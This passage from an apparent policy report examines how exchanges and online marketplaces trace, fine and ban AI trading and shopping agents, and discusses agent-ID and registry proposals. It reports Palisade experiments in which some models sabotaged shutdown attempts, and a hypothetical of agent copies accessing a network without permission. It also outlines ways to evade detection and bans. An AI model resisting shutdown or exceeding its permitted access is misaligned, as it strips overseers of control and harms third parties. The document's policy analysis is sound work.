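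The static address lets an investigator trace an order to a particular connection, but not to the person using it. Zerodha tells customers that family members can share an address. SEBI also lets customers use their own registered algorithm for a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents only. Both allowances are sensible for ordinary households, but they would make it harder to tell whether a relative's account was independent.

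SEBI treats the broker as the principal and an outside company that provides algorithms as the broker's agent, in the traditional legal sense of those terms. SEBI doesn't regulate these companies directly. The exchange keeps a list of approved ones, and the broker must vet them and handle any complaints about them. According to Zerodha's summary, the broker is "fully liable for all orders", including those from a customer's own algorithm, though NSE leaves that algorithm's profits and losses with the customer. The CME, by contrast, may treat vendors as agents of the trader who hired them.

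The strictest rules apply to "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. An AI agent sold by an outside provider would almost certainly be one. Its provider would have to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and register the algorithm again whenever its logic changed. These requirements seem hard to apply to a language model, because its developer may update it every few weeks, and an agent that generates its strategy from the morning's news has no fixed logic to register.

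The rules were due to start on 1 August 2025, but SEBI (2025) postponed them to 1 October after brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time. It then decided to phase them in. TaxGuru reports that brokers who missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail customers for API trading from 5 January 2026. The whole framework became compulsory for every broker on 1 April 2026, a date also given in Business Standard's *Sebi extends retail algo trading rollout, full compliance by April 2026*.

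When a registered algorithm misbehaves, an Indian exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders that carry its ID. Zerodha notes that an outside provider's ID is valid across brokers, so the exchange should be able to halt the product for all customers at once. The CME can also cut off a trader quickly, but its operator IDs don't show who else is running the same software. The CME would have to find the other users by studying their trades or by asking.

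This advantage disappears below ten orders per second, where many unrelated algorithms share a generic ID. That rate is slow for a professional trading firm but more than enough for a language model, which often needs several seconds to reach a decision. A spoofer can also stay below it by placing a few large orders instead of many small ones. The threshold is a reasonable way to find fast algorithms, but most agents run by ordinary customers would fall below it.

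### Robinhood, Coinbase and a letter from Congress

Most AI agents at American retail brokers currently trade shares, which the CME's rules don't cover. Robinhood's service launched in May with shares only, although the company said futures would follow. For share trading, FINRA and the American stock exchanges can discipline brokers and their staff, but generally not the brokers' customers. If a customer's agent spoofs the market for Ford shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a prosecutor can take the customer to court. If neither does, it is up to the broker to close the account.

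According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer opens and funds. It can still read the balances, positions and order histories of the customer's other Robinhood accounts. The customer must approve each trade by the built-in agent unless they switch this off, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*. The separate account protects the customer's savings from the agent but does less for other traders, although it limits how much money the agent can put behind its orders.

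A separate account also makes it easier to work out who did what, because its trades probably came from the agent and it belongs to one named individual. Robinhood promised at the launch that if a trade looked wrong, its support team could review what the customer had asked the agent to do and what the agent did. A broker's record would be much more useful to an investigator than a file on the customer's computer, but Robinhood didn't explain how it would see instructions that a customer typed into another company's AI product.

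Robinhood leaves customers responsible for their agents' trades and tells them that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. It was more explicit with employees who tested its built-in agent before release. In the *AI Agent Agreement*, they acknowledged that the agent's orders might amount to spoofing or wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) and accepted full responsibility "regardless of whether you intended it". Customers' terms for the built-in agent may differ.

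That clause might hurt a tester in court, because someone who signed a warning about spoofing can't easily claim they never considered the possibility. The warning could also be awkward for Robinhood, because it built the tools that connect the model to its trading system, and its lawyers evidently foresaw that the combination might manipulate a market.

Roberts reports that Robinhood compares following an agent's suggestions, or letting it act, to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is fair for suggestions, but a friend can't normally place orders in a customer's brokerage account. Under the CME's notice, anyone who develops an automated system or can modify it must take reasonable steps to stop it from disrupting the market. If Robinhood's built-in agent starts trading futures on the CME, the company and the customer might both have to supervise it.

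Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, opened its accounts to agents on 11 June (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Customers can give the agent an isolated portfolio or let it use their main account. The isolated version is stricter than Robinhood's because the agent can't see the customer's other holdings. Coinbase said customers would "soon" be able to cap the size of trades, so they could not do this at launch. It also said its usual transaction monitoring would cover agents' payments. It did not say in the announcement who would be held responsible if an agent manipulated a market.

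A Coinbase subsidiary registered with both the SEC and the National Futures Association runs Coinbase's own in-app adviser, so regulators have an obvious firm to pursue if its advice breaks their rules. There is no comparable firm when a customer connects a general-purpose chatbot.

Some members of Congress want the SEC to say who is responsible. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent its chairman 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. They asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether a broker keeps all its duties, including supervision and record-keeping, when a customer chooses an outside agent. By mid-August the SEC had apparently published no reply.

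The letter's questions are good, particularly the one about brokers, but the letter is mostly about protecting investors from their own agents. It mentions market manipulation but doesn't address how anyone would find the customer behind a manipulative agent or keep that customer out afterwards.

### Ana's two companies

Ana trades futures, so the CME can reach her directly. Her company's orders must carry someone's operator ID, most likely hers. When the exchange notices the spoofing, it asks the clearing member for the name and should have it the same day. Her company is then in serious trouble for failing to supervise the agent, which it let run unattended. If it also didn't test the agent or set up alerts, those are further failures to supervise. The exchange could also charge Ana personally, since her ID was on orders she wasn't monitoring.

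The company might pay a fine between the CME's median of $40,000 and the $125,000 paid by the firm with the faulty system, and also return its gains. This is a guess based on cases about different conduct. The broker would probably pay nothing for a first offence if it acted after learning of it. The model provider would pay nothing to the exchange.

The rules work much less well on the second company. It has its own account, perhaps with a different clearing member, and a new operator ID unconnected to the old one. The exchange encourages brokers to investigate when a new customer's name or identity might match that of a banned party, but neither the second company's name nor its director's matches. If the exchange asks who operates the agent, it may get a truthful answer that doesn't help, because Ana's cousin could really be monitoring the software. Rule 576 identifies the person doing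 that, but the exchange needs to know who receives the profits.

An Indian-style label might help, depending on where the agent came from. If Ana set it up herself, it could place the 500 contracts as five large orders, sell her 20 with a sixth, and stay below ten orders per second. Both companies' orders would then carry the same generic ID as those of many honest customers. If both companies had bought the agent from a registered provider, their orders would carry that product's own ID. The exchange could then block both companies at once without knowing who owned them, but it would also shut out every customer whose copy of the agent had followed the rules.

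## Who is suspended when an agent breaks a platform's or marketplace's rules

Amazon and eBay, like an Indian exchange, can punish one customer or block a whole AI product. Their terms of service let them do either without a regulator's approval, and they rarely hold anything like a hearing first.

Most penalties apply to an account. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) lets the company refuse service, cancel orders or close accounts "in its sole discretion". Sellers have more to lose than shoppers, because their contract lets Amazon permanently keep money it owes them if it decides that they have used an account for fraud or repeatedly broken its policies. For a large shop, that loss could be far greater than a typical CME fine. Marketplaces also use milder penalties. In a response to the American road-safety regulator, eBay described removing airbag listings that broke its rules, barring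 some sellers from offering airbags and expelling others from the site.

European law limits this discretion somewhat. Platforms in the EU must give reasons when they suspend a user, and all but the smallest must let the user complain free of charge.

To keep a suspended user out, a marketplace checks whether a new account shares details with the suspended one, such as a bank card, an address, a tax number or a device. A website can often recognise a computer from its browser settings, but agents make this method less useful. If an agent runs on its provider's servers, it may share those computers with thousands of other customers' agents, and blocking the device would block them all. If it runs on the user's laptop, blocking the device would also block the user. A bank account is more useful than a device because a bank has checked who holds it.

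### What Amazon and eBay require of agents

Amazon allows agents as long as they declare themselves. Its conditions define an agent as software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. The agent must put the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string, the text a browser sends with every request to identify itself. It must not imitate the speed of human typing or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. It must answer truthfully if Amazon asks whether it is human, and leave if Amazon asks it to. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, which tracks changes to the terms, shows that the identification rule was still in the version dated 14 August 2026.

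The string identifies the product but not the person using it. Amazon usually knows who that person is, because the agent is logged in to their account. Account holders accept responsibility for "all activities that occur under your account", so Amazon can close an account without working out whether the human or the software broke the rule.

Amazon's agent terms also apply to anyone who "enables" an agent to use the site. This looks like an attempt to cover providers, but a contract binds only a company that has accepted it.

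In March 2026, Amazon added an Agent Policy to its separate agreement with sellers, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*. In its notice to sellers, Amazon requires their agents to identify themselves as automated, follow the policy at all times and stop when asked. Besides sellers with a new AI assistant, the policy affects the many who have used software to adjust their prices for years.

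eBay is stricter. Since 20 February 2026 its user agreement has prohibited "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and anything else that tries to order without human review, unless eBay has given permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. (An LLM is a large language model.) An agent that honestly announces itself to eBay is still breaking the rules if eBay hasn't approved it. The ban isn't limited to purchases either. In a statement that appears in CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*, eBay said that unauthorised agents may not access the platform at all.

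Modern Retail (2025) found a similar policy in eBay's instructions for automated visitors, which warn that unauthorised agents at the checkout "may result in legal action". Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses, had already published very similar wording. Morton (2026) reports in *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* that the resale site Depop will restrict agents in its American terms from 1 January 2027.

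eBay has also started to block agents technically. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a man or woman who had used Meta's agent for several weeks to compile a daily list of watches for sale. One day Muse could no longer retrieve anything and reported that eBay had blocked it. Journalists at The Verge then tried other searches and got inconsistent results. Sometimes Muse sent them to outside websites that copied eBay's listings. eBay wouldn't say whether it had introduced new limits, but it described its approach to outside agents as selective.

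A block like this applies to Meta's product, not to the user's eBay account. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) reported on 2 December that some users were still getting around the bans by eBay and other sites.

### How Amazon sued Perplexity and lost its injunction

The main legal test of these rules concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains how it works. When someone asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the browser carries them out. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

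Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to put anything in the user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter and then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's anti-hacking law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising. That may well be part of the motive, since adverts have less influence on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product. But a shop can reasonably want to know which of its visitors are software, whatever it earns from advertising.

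On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Under its terms, set out in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity had to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems, stop creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, and destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that users' permission was not enough for a company to keep using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop.

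Perplexity appealed, and about a week later two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the order, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

On 4 August a Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win on either statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passages of the ruling. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant could not be the "whoever", because it is "a tool, not a person". They also held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with them. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser.

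They distinguished *Power Ventures*, reasoning that the earlier court had focused on whether the company had authorisation and had merely assumed that the company was the one accessing Facebook.

The panel's treatment of the California law is less convincing. That law also covers a person who causes the access, and Perplexity's servers determine where the browser goes next. It seems natural to call that a cause. The panel nevertheless concluded, as it had under the federal law, that the user was responsible for the access.

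Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the panel's ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel had sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can continue its lawsuit without the injunction.

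### What Amazon can still do

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that websites now face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar". The panel considered two statutes and one product at a preliminary stage, and it limited its ruling to "access" under the hacking laws on the facts before it. The result could have been different if Perplexity's servers had logged in to Amazon themselves, as some other agents' servers do. The panel also didn't decide that Comet's users had authorisation to bring an agent with them.

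Amazon can also keep agents out without a statute, by slowing down or blocking traffic that looks automated. The ruling does not require it to serve an agent it has detected.

Amazon can also rely on its contract with users. In a footnote, the judges said that their decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. Someone who shops with an undeclared agent is breaking those terms. Closing that person's account is much cheaper than suing, and in a lawsuit Amazon would have to prove a loss from a customer who bought something. Any such dispute would now probably go to a private arbitrator. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) summarises a revision, effective ten days after the ruling, that moves disputes between Amazon and its users out of court.

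Perplexity is harder to sue for breach of contract, because Amazon would have to show that the company itself accepted the conditions, for instance by opening accounts to test Comet. Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of inducing users to break their own contracts. That is a tort (a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract between the two sides), and the panel expressly left tort claims open. Ropes & Gray also mentions unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with someone's servers.

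These claims can succeed when claims under the hacking law fail. In 2022, the data company hiQ won a ruling that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking. Later that year, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake ones. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Perplexity could similarly win the argument about "access" and still have to stop operating on Amazon.

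Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's article, points to a case Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. On Goldman's reading, the brokers operated the software while RMG kept helping them, for instance by routing their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. He expects courts to look closely at how much an AI provider does for its users. At some point the provider would legally become the one acting, but nobody knows where that point is.

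### Why the shopper may pay for the provider's decision

If the user accesses Amazon, the user's account is the natural thing to suspend. But Perplexity, not Comet's users, decided to keep the assistant's name out of the user-agent string, and most users have probably never heard of a user-agent string. Suspended users would lose their order history and any subscription tied to the account, while Perplexity would lose nothing directly.

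Suspensions could still hurt Perplexity indirectly. If Amazon closed a few thousand accounts and said why, many people would stop shopping with Comet. But Amazon would be suspending its own paying customers to pressure another company, and some of them would shop elsewhere, so a marketplace will usually prefer to block the product.

To do that, it has to recognise the product, and Amazon's rule gives providers little reason to cooperate, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block while one that doesn't can shop until someone notices. Perplexity's refusal therefore makes commercial sense. The rule would work better if agents that identified themselves got something in return, such as reliable access.

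eBay's system of permissions could provide this. A provider that has eBay's approval has something to lose, and eBay can write penalties into the agreement with it. The sanction would then reach the company that designed the agent. This only works if unapproved agents can't easily get the same access without asking.

At present they often can, especially when they work inside the user's own browser. Suppose a man logs in to Amazon and leaves Comet's assistant to buy printer ink. The assistant uses his existing login, sends requests from his computer over his home internet connection, and pays with the card saved in his account. Amazon would see much the same thing if he had bought the ink himself.

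The remaining way to detect an agent is by its behaviour, since software may click at suspiciously regular intervals or read a long page in half a second. This is presumably why Amazon's terms forbid agents to copy human timing, but a provider willing to omit the agent's name could also add random pauses. Stricter detection would catch more agents but also more humans, including people who navigate by keyboard or use software for the blind. Banning them would be a bad mistake, and they would find it hard to prove that they were not machines.

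Newer schemes have the agent sign its requests cryptographically, so that a site can verify which agent sent them. A signature can identify an agent whose provider chooses to take part, but it doesn't expose an agent passing as a person.

Amazon may not know that an agent bought the ink, but it knows whose account paid for it and where to send the parcel. That is often enough to punish the principal. Ana's second trading company is a harder case because the account itself points to someone else. On marketplaces, this problem arises mostly with sellers, who can make substantial money from a false identity.

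### What a marketplace must know about its sellers

Suppose Ana also sells phone cases on Amazon. She tells an agent to increase sales, and it starts posting fake reviews of her products. Amazon closes the shop. A copy of the agent can set up a new shop in an afternoon, with new photographs and a new brand name, so how well the ban works depends on what Amazon has to ask the person opening the new shop.

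The relevant laws are the INFORM Consumers Act in the United States, in force since June 2023, and Article 30 of the Digital Services Act in the EU, which has applied since February 2024. Lawmakers wrote both mainly to discourage the sale of stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods, and neither mentions AI agents.

| | INFORM Consumers Act | Article 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers covered | Those with at least 200 sales of new goods and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months | All businesses selling to consumers in the EU |
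| Deadline | 10 days after reaching the threshold to collect the data, and 10 more to verify it | Before the business starts selling |
| Identity | Name; for a company, an official business document or the ID of someone acting for it | Name, address, any trade register number, and a copy of an ID document or an electronic ID |
| Money | Bank account and tax number | Payment account |
| Contact details | Email and telephone | Email and telephone |
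| Penalty for the marketplace | More than $50,000 per violation | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Under the American act, both conditions in the first row must be met within a single 12-month period during the previous two years, and only sales paid for through the marketplace count. If a seller doesn't supply the data, the marketplace must suspend its sales. Sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue must also give their customers a name and contact details, with some protection for people who work from home.

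The thresholds leave a gap for someone who can replace a shop quickly. Ana could sell 199 phone cases at $25 each, take almost $5,000, and close the shop before the act required Amazon to ask for anything. She could take far more with expensive goods, because the act covers only sellers who pass both the sales and revenue thresholds. An agent removes most of the extra work of running ten small shops instead of one. Amazon asks new sellers for identification well before the law requires it, so the gap matters more on marketplaces that do only the legal minimum.

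The EU has no such threshold, but it exempts small marketplaces and people who sell privately. A marketplace must make "best efforts" to check a seller's information against free official databases or ask for supporting documents, but it doesn't have to visit the seller. If the marketplace has reason to think a detail is wrong and the seller doesn't correct it, it must suspend the seller.

Both laws make it harder to invent a seller, but they do much less to stop a real person from standing in for someone else. Under the American act, a company can meet the identity requirement with the ID of an individual acting on its behalf, even one who owns none of it, so Ana could have her cousin supply the ID. The bank account is probably the better clue, since Ana will want the money to reach her eventually, but Amazon sees only the account it pays into.

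Neither law requires a marketplace to compare new sellers with those it has expelled, although it has the data to do so. Article 30 makes this harder, because the marketplace must keep a seller's information for six months after their contract ends and then delete it. Tax rules require platforms to hold some of the same details for years, but it is not obvious that they may use tax records to recognise a banned seller. If they can't, Ana might be able to rejoin unrecognised six months after her contract ends.

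Neither law covers shoppers. Someone whose Amazon account is closed for using an undeclared agent can try to open another with a different email address and card, and a relative's card may work.

### How often banned sellers come back

Marketplaces rely heavily on bans, but there is little evidence on how often expelled sellers return. Neither Amazon nor eBay appears to publish this figure.

Amazon's annual brand protection reports come closest to showing how often suspended sellers return. They count the times Amazon stopped "bad actors" from opening selling accounts: 6 million in 2020, 800,000 in 2022 and 700,000 in 2023. Amazon credits the decline to its checks, which it says discourage people from trying. That's plausible, but the count leaves out everyone who got through, mixes returning sellers with first-time fraudsters, and could include thousands of attempts by one person.

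In May 2023 Amazon (2023) and the camera maker Canon filed suit in Seattle against a group of sellers, alleging that they had hidden behind fictitious names, unregistered businesses and falsified government IDs and payment details. The INFORM Act took effect seven weeks later, so Amazon was already collecting identity documents before then and had evidently accepted falsified ones. The case covers only one group of defendants, and their accounts may not have been replacements for banned ones.

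Marketplaces could more usefully publish how many new accounts they close each year after linking them to an earlier ban. That count would still miss banned sellers who return unrecognised. To estimate how many there are, a marketplace could investigate the owners of a random sample of new shops much more thoroughly than usual, although this would cost money and the result might embarrass the marketplace.

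## What it means to identify an AI agent

A venue that bans an agent has to choose which identifier to put on its ban list. It could list the name of an AI model, the number of one running copy, a product name, an account number or a person's name. Depending on the choice, the ban might stop one copy for a few minutes or shut out thousands of innocent customers.

### Five things an identifier could name

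A model is the trained software, such as a particular version of Claude, and millions of people may use the same one. A running instance is one copy of the model at work, with its own instructions and history. A deployed product is a model that a company has packaged with instructions and tools, like the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The other two candidates, the account the agent uses and the principal it acts for, aren't part of the software.

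Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, draw a similar distinction and point out that these identities last for very different lengths of time. A model stays the same until someone retrains it, while a running process may exist only briefly. Philosophers have proposed more units. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six from the literature, including a lineage of models and a character. A venue can leave most of that debate alone, because it only needs an identifier that helps it enforce its rules. Three awkward situations show how the candidates differ:

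| The identifier names | The agent copies itself | Someone swaps its model overnight | Several companies' models work as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Same for every copy, and for strangers' agents | Changes | Several identifiers, none covering the group |
| A running instance | New for each copy | Usually changes | One for each member, often short-lived |
| A deployed product | Same for every copy, and for other customers | Usually stays the same | Covers the group only if one company sells it as a product |
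| An account | Same if the copies share the account | Stays the same | Same if the group uses one account |
| A principal | Stays the same | Stays the same | Same if one principal set up the group |

If Ana's agent makes ten copies of itself, banning the instance that spoofed the market leaves ten others trading. Banning the model would stop all of them, but it would also cut off every honest customer who uses it. Otsuka and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run them on many machines.

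Model swaps are routine. A provider may replace the model behind a product overnight, and a customer can often switch to another company's model by changing a setting. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) treats a secret swap as an attack, since an agent could earn a good reputation with one model and then act with a malicious one. The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin, whose view *This Is So Claude!* summarises, hold that a change of model ends the old instance even if the user's conversation continues. That may be right as philosophy, but it would be a poor rule for an exchange, because Ana could escape a ban by switching models. The exchange might still want to know about the swap, since a new model can behave differently and may need testing again.

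In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built an agent that can't swap its model unnoticed. The agent has a private key, a secret number that lets its holder sign messages. A formula turns the key into the model's weights, and a blockchain (a shared public ledger that many computers maintain) stores a fingerprint of those weights. When Suzuki substituted different weights, the blockchain rejected the agent's next step. But the model had only 416 weights, while a language model has billions. A more basic obstacle is that the key fixes the weights at effectively random values, whereas a language model gets its abilities from weights that training has adjusted. The method therefore can't be applied directly to the agents that people now use to trade.

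*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case set in 2030. A householder lets a Claude app speed up their home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a GPT model, send out cheap Qwen models to examine nearby networks, and coordinate with Alexa. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the Claude instance that approved the connection. It may have belonged to the householder or to an outside mapping service that the Qwen agents had consulted.

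Identifying an agent by its account or principal works best in these cases because neither changes when the software does. But this only helps once someone has connected the instance to one of them, and the account holder may not be the principal, as with Ana's second company.

### Which kind of identity a fine or an expulsion needs

Thin identity links an AI agent to a responsible human. Arbel and colleagues also describe thick identity, which is more ambitious. It requires sorting AI systems into separate agents that last over time, each with its own coherent goals, and then working out which agent did what.

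Some argue that thin identity, which links an AI agent only to the person or firm behind it, isn't enough. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, which probably had no way of knowing what the employee was planning. AI agents also make many decisions that no human sees. If they pursue goals and respond to incentives, a penalty that sets back an agent's goals should change its behaviour.

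The penalty must then fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what her sister Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about her twin, punishing the twin won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, or one will take the blame while the other carries on.

Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that a surviving copy may matter to some models, although the more alarming prompt could also explain the difference.

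For a fine, thin identity is enough. The exchange has to trace one past act to someone who can pay. In law today's agents own nothing that a fine could take, so telling them apart adds little. (Arbel and colleagues would change this by having agents run a new kind of company with assets of its own.)

Expulsion also depends on thin identity, but requires much more of it. To recognise Ana when she comes back, the exchange must know who is behind every new account, including those that have done nothing wrong, and be able to tell when two accounts lead to the same person. A system that could only reveal the name behind a suspicious order would be enough to fine Ana, but not to keep her out.

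If Ana sold her agent to a friend and it went on spoofing, the exchange could punish the friend for poor supervision, or block the product as Indian exchanges can, without working out the agent's goals. It would need thick identity only if the expulsion were meant to deter the agent itself. That seems a long way off, because investigators have to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and as Arbel and colleagues concede, two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

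### An ID for each running instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, defined roughly as one user's chat session. The ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which can be any information about the instance. In the paper's most detailed version, one part of the identifier names the system and the other names the instance. The attributes include a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that this one came from or created.

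The provider, which the paper calls the deployer, issues the ID and sends it whenever the agent contacts an outside service. A digital signature can show which provider issued the ID. The provider must also bind the ID to the agent's own messages, because otherwise an impostor could attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

The ID needn't name the user. Chan and colleagues would add a user identifier only where the stakes are high, and they suggest that perhaps only government authorities should see it. In other cases, an investigator would have to ask the provider who the user is. In their example, a user's agent creates sub-agents with several providers and has them make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID. The police follow the links back to the original agent, and its provider's records lead to the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the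 user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

This would give an exchange a way to identify Ana without going through her broker. If she ran both companies' agents on one AI subscription, the provider's records would connect them even though the trading accounts did not. But she could take out a second subscription, and AI companies usually ask new customers for much less proof of identity than brokers do.

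Most users would have little reason to present an ID unless they got something for it. Chan and colleagues think that access could be the reward:

- Governments could require banks to ask for an ID when an agent makes a large transaction.
- Online services could slow down agents that don't present one.
- Businesses and people's own AI assistants could refuse to deal with agents that lack an ID, much as web browsers warn people about sites without a valid security certificate.

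Amazon's identification rule offers no such reward. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments and want services to stay open to agents without IDs. That is reasonable for a search engine, but an exchange that followed this advice would let Ana's next agent trade without an ID, though more slowly.

They acknowledge other limits to the scheme. A provider can't detect every new instance. If a user writes a program that combines the answers of two companies' models, neither company knows about the combination. A user can also break the link between an old instance and a new one by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

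People who run a model on their own computers have no provider to issue an ID, which may be the largest gap for a venue. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites, but they leave the details to later work. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, and an equivalent check on an agent wouldn't reveal who owned it.

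Even a genuine ID can mislead if its owner lends it to someone else or uses it to buy things for a person who couldn't get one, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for teenagers. The attributes it lists may also be out of date. If someone forges an ID, an innocent user may get the blame and lack the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence in an investigation.

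### Why participants can't check each other's identities

Some designers would rather have participants check one another than rely on a central issuer. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that this can't ensure that the participants are distinct, except under conditions that large networks don't meet. In a Sybil attack, as Douceur called it, one party uses many identities that appear to be separate participants.

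In Douceur's model, participants know each other only through the messages they exchange. A cryptographic key can prove that two messages came from the same source, but not that two keys belong to different parties, because anyone can make as many keys as they like.

The only direct test is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone. A participant could, for example, ask every identity to solve a hard mathematical puzzle within a minute. Douceur proves four results about tests of this kind:

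1. The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If an attacker has ρ times that participant's resources, it can pass the test ρ times and present ρ identities. Someone with the power of 50 ordinary computers can pose as 50 participants.
2. Everyone must take the test at the same moment. Otherwise an attacker can pass it under one name, then use the same computer to pass it under the next, without limit.
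3. Suppose the system admits anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for. Once an attacker controls q accepted identities, they can vouch for an unlimited number of fake ones. If q is 3, the attacker needs only three.
4. Suppose there are C honest participants, and they run their tests at different times. Even an attacker with minimal resources can then present a different identity to each group of q participants and collect C/q identities, rounded down. With 30 honest participants and q at 3, that makes ten.

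To prevent this, participants would need nearly equal resources, and everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time. Each identity would also need more participants to vouch for it than there are dishonest participants. Douceur thought these conditions were unrealistic for any large network. They look even less realistic for AI agents, whose owners can rent extra computing power for a few minutes.

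The alternative is a trusted issuer. Douceur points out that a system may depend on one without its designers noticing. A system that counts internet addresses, for instance, relies on the organisations that allocate them, and can become insecure if they change how they allocate them.

An exchange is in a better position than Douceur's participants because it can ask for passports and company documents. But the issuer has to count the people behind the companies, not just the companies. A company register can reliably show that Ana's two companies are distinct, and she may be entitled to own both, but the exchange would still have two participants with one person behind them.

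### The registry proposed in August 2026

The most concrete recent plan for a trusted issuer came from a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026, which brought together 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Hadfield and colleagues describe the design. If Ana's first company used it, the process would go roughly like this:

1. **Registration.** The company registers its agent with an independent registry, which records the company as the principal.
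2. **Identifier.** The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's licence plate, this tells a stranger very little, but the registry can trace it to the principal.
3. **Profile.** The registry also stores a profile of the agent. This lists the model and provider, any tests the agent has been through, the principal's name, and what the agent may do and who approved it.
4. **Queries.** Anyone dealing with the agent can choose how much to check. A website selling a cheap report might ignore identity or confirm only that the identifier exists, while an exchange might ask for parts of the profile. The agent can be set to permit such queries.
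5. **Escrow.** A neutral third party can hold the sensitive data, including the link between the identifier and Ana's company.
6. **Disclosure.** If the agent causes harm, the third party releases some or all of the data in response to legal process.

This scheme is designed to trace an agent to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can be sued. It should therefore be usable for imposing fines, if the registry has checked who the principal is. However, the CME can already get a trader's name from the clearing member on request, without going to court, so it would be worse off under the registry if it had to wait for legal process. The CME could avoid this by requiring every agent to disclose its principal before trading, which the tiered queries allow.

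Hadfield and colleagues don't say whether all of a person's agents would share an identifier, so it is unclear whether the scheme would support an expulsion. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each website sees a different identifier for the same user, so two sites can't match their records. Hadfield and colleagues describe registering agents one at a time. If each agent gets a new identifier, Ana's next agent will appear to belong to someone else.

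The registry could instead give each principal one permanent identifier per venue. With this small change to the design, the exchange could ban Ana without learning her name, because every agent she registered later would carry the same identifier.

That wouldn't catch Ana's second company, which is a different legal person. The registry would have to identify the company's human owner. If there were several competing registries, they would also need to compare records, or she could register with another one.

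Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law and could start with industry adopting it voluntarily. Honest firms might well join to make their agents easier to trust, but someone planning to manipulate a market would register only if unregistered agents could not trade there.

### Registries that end at a key

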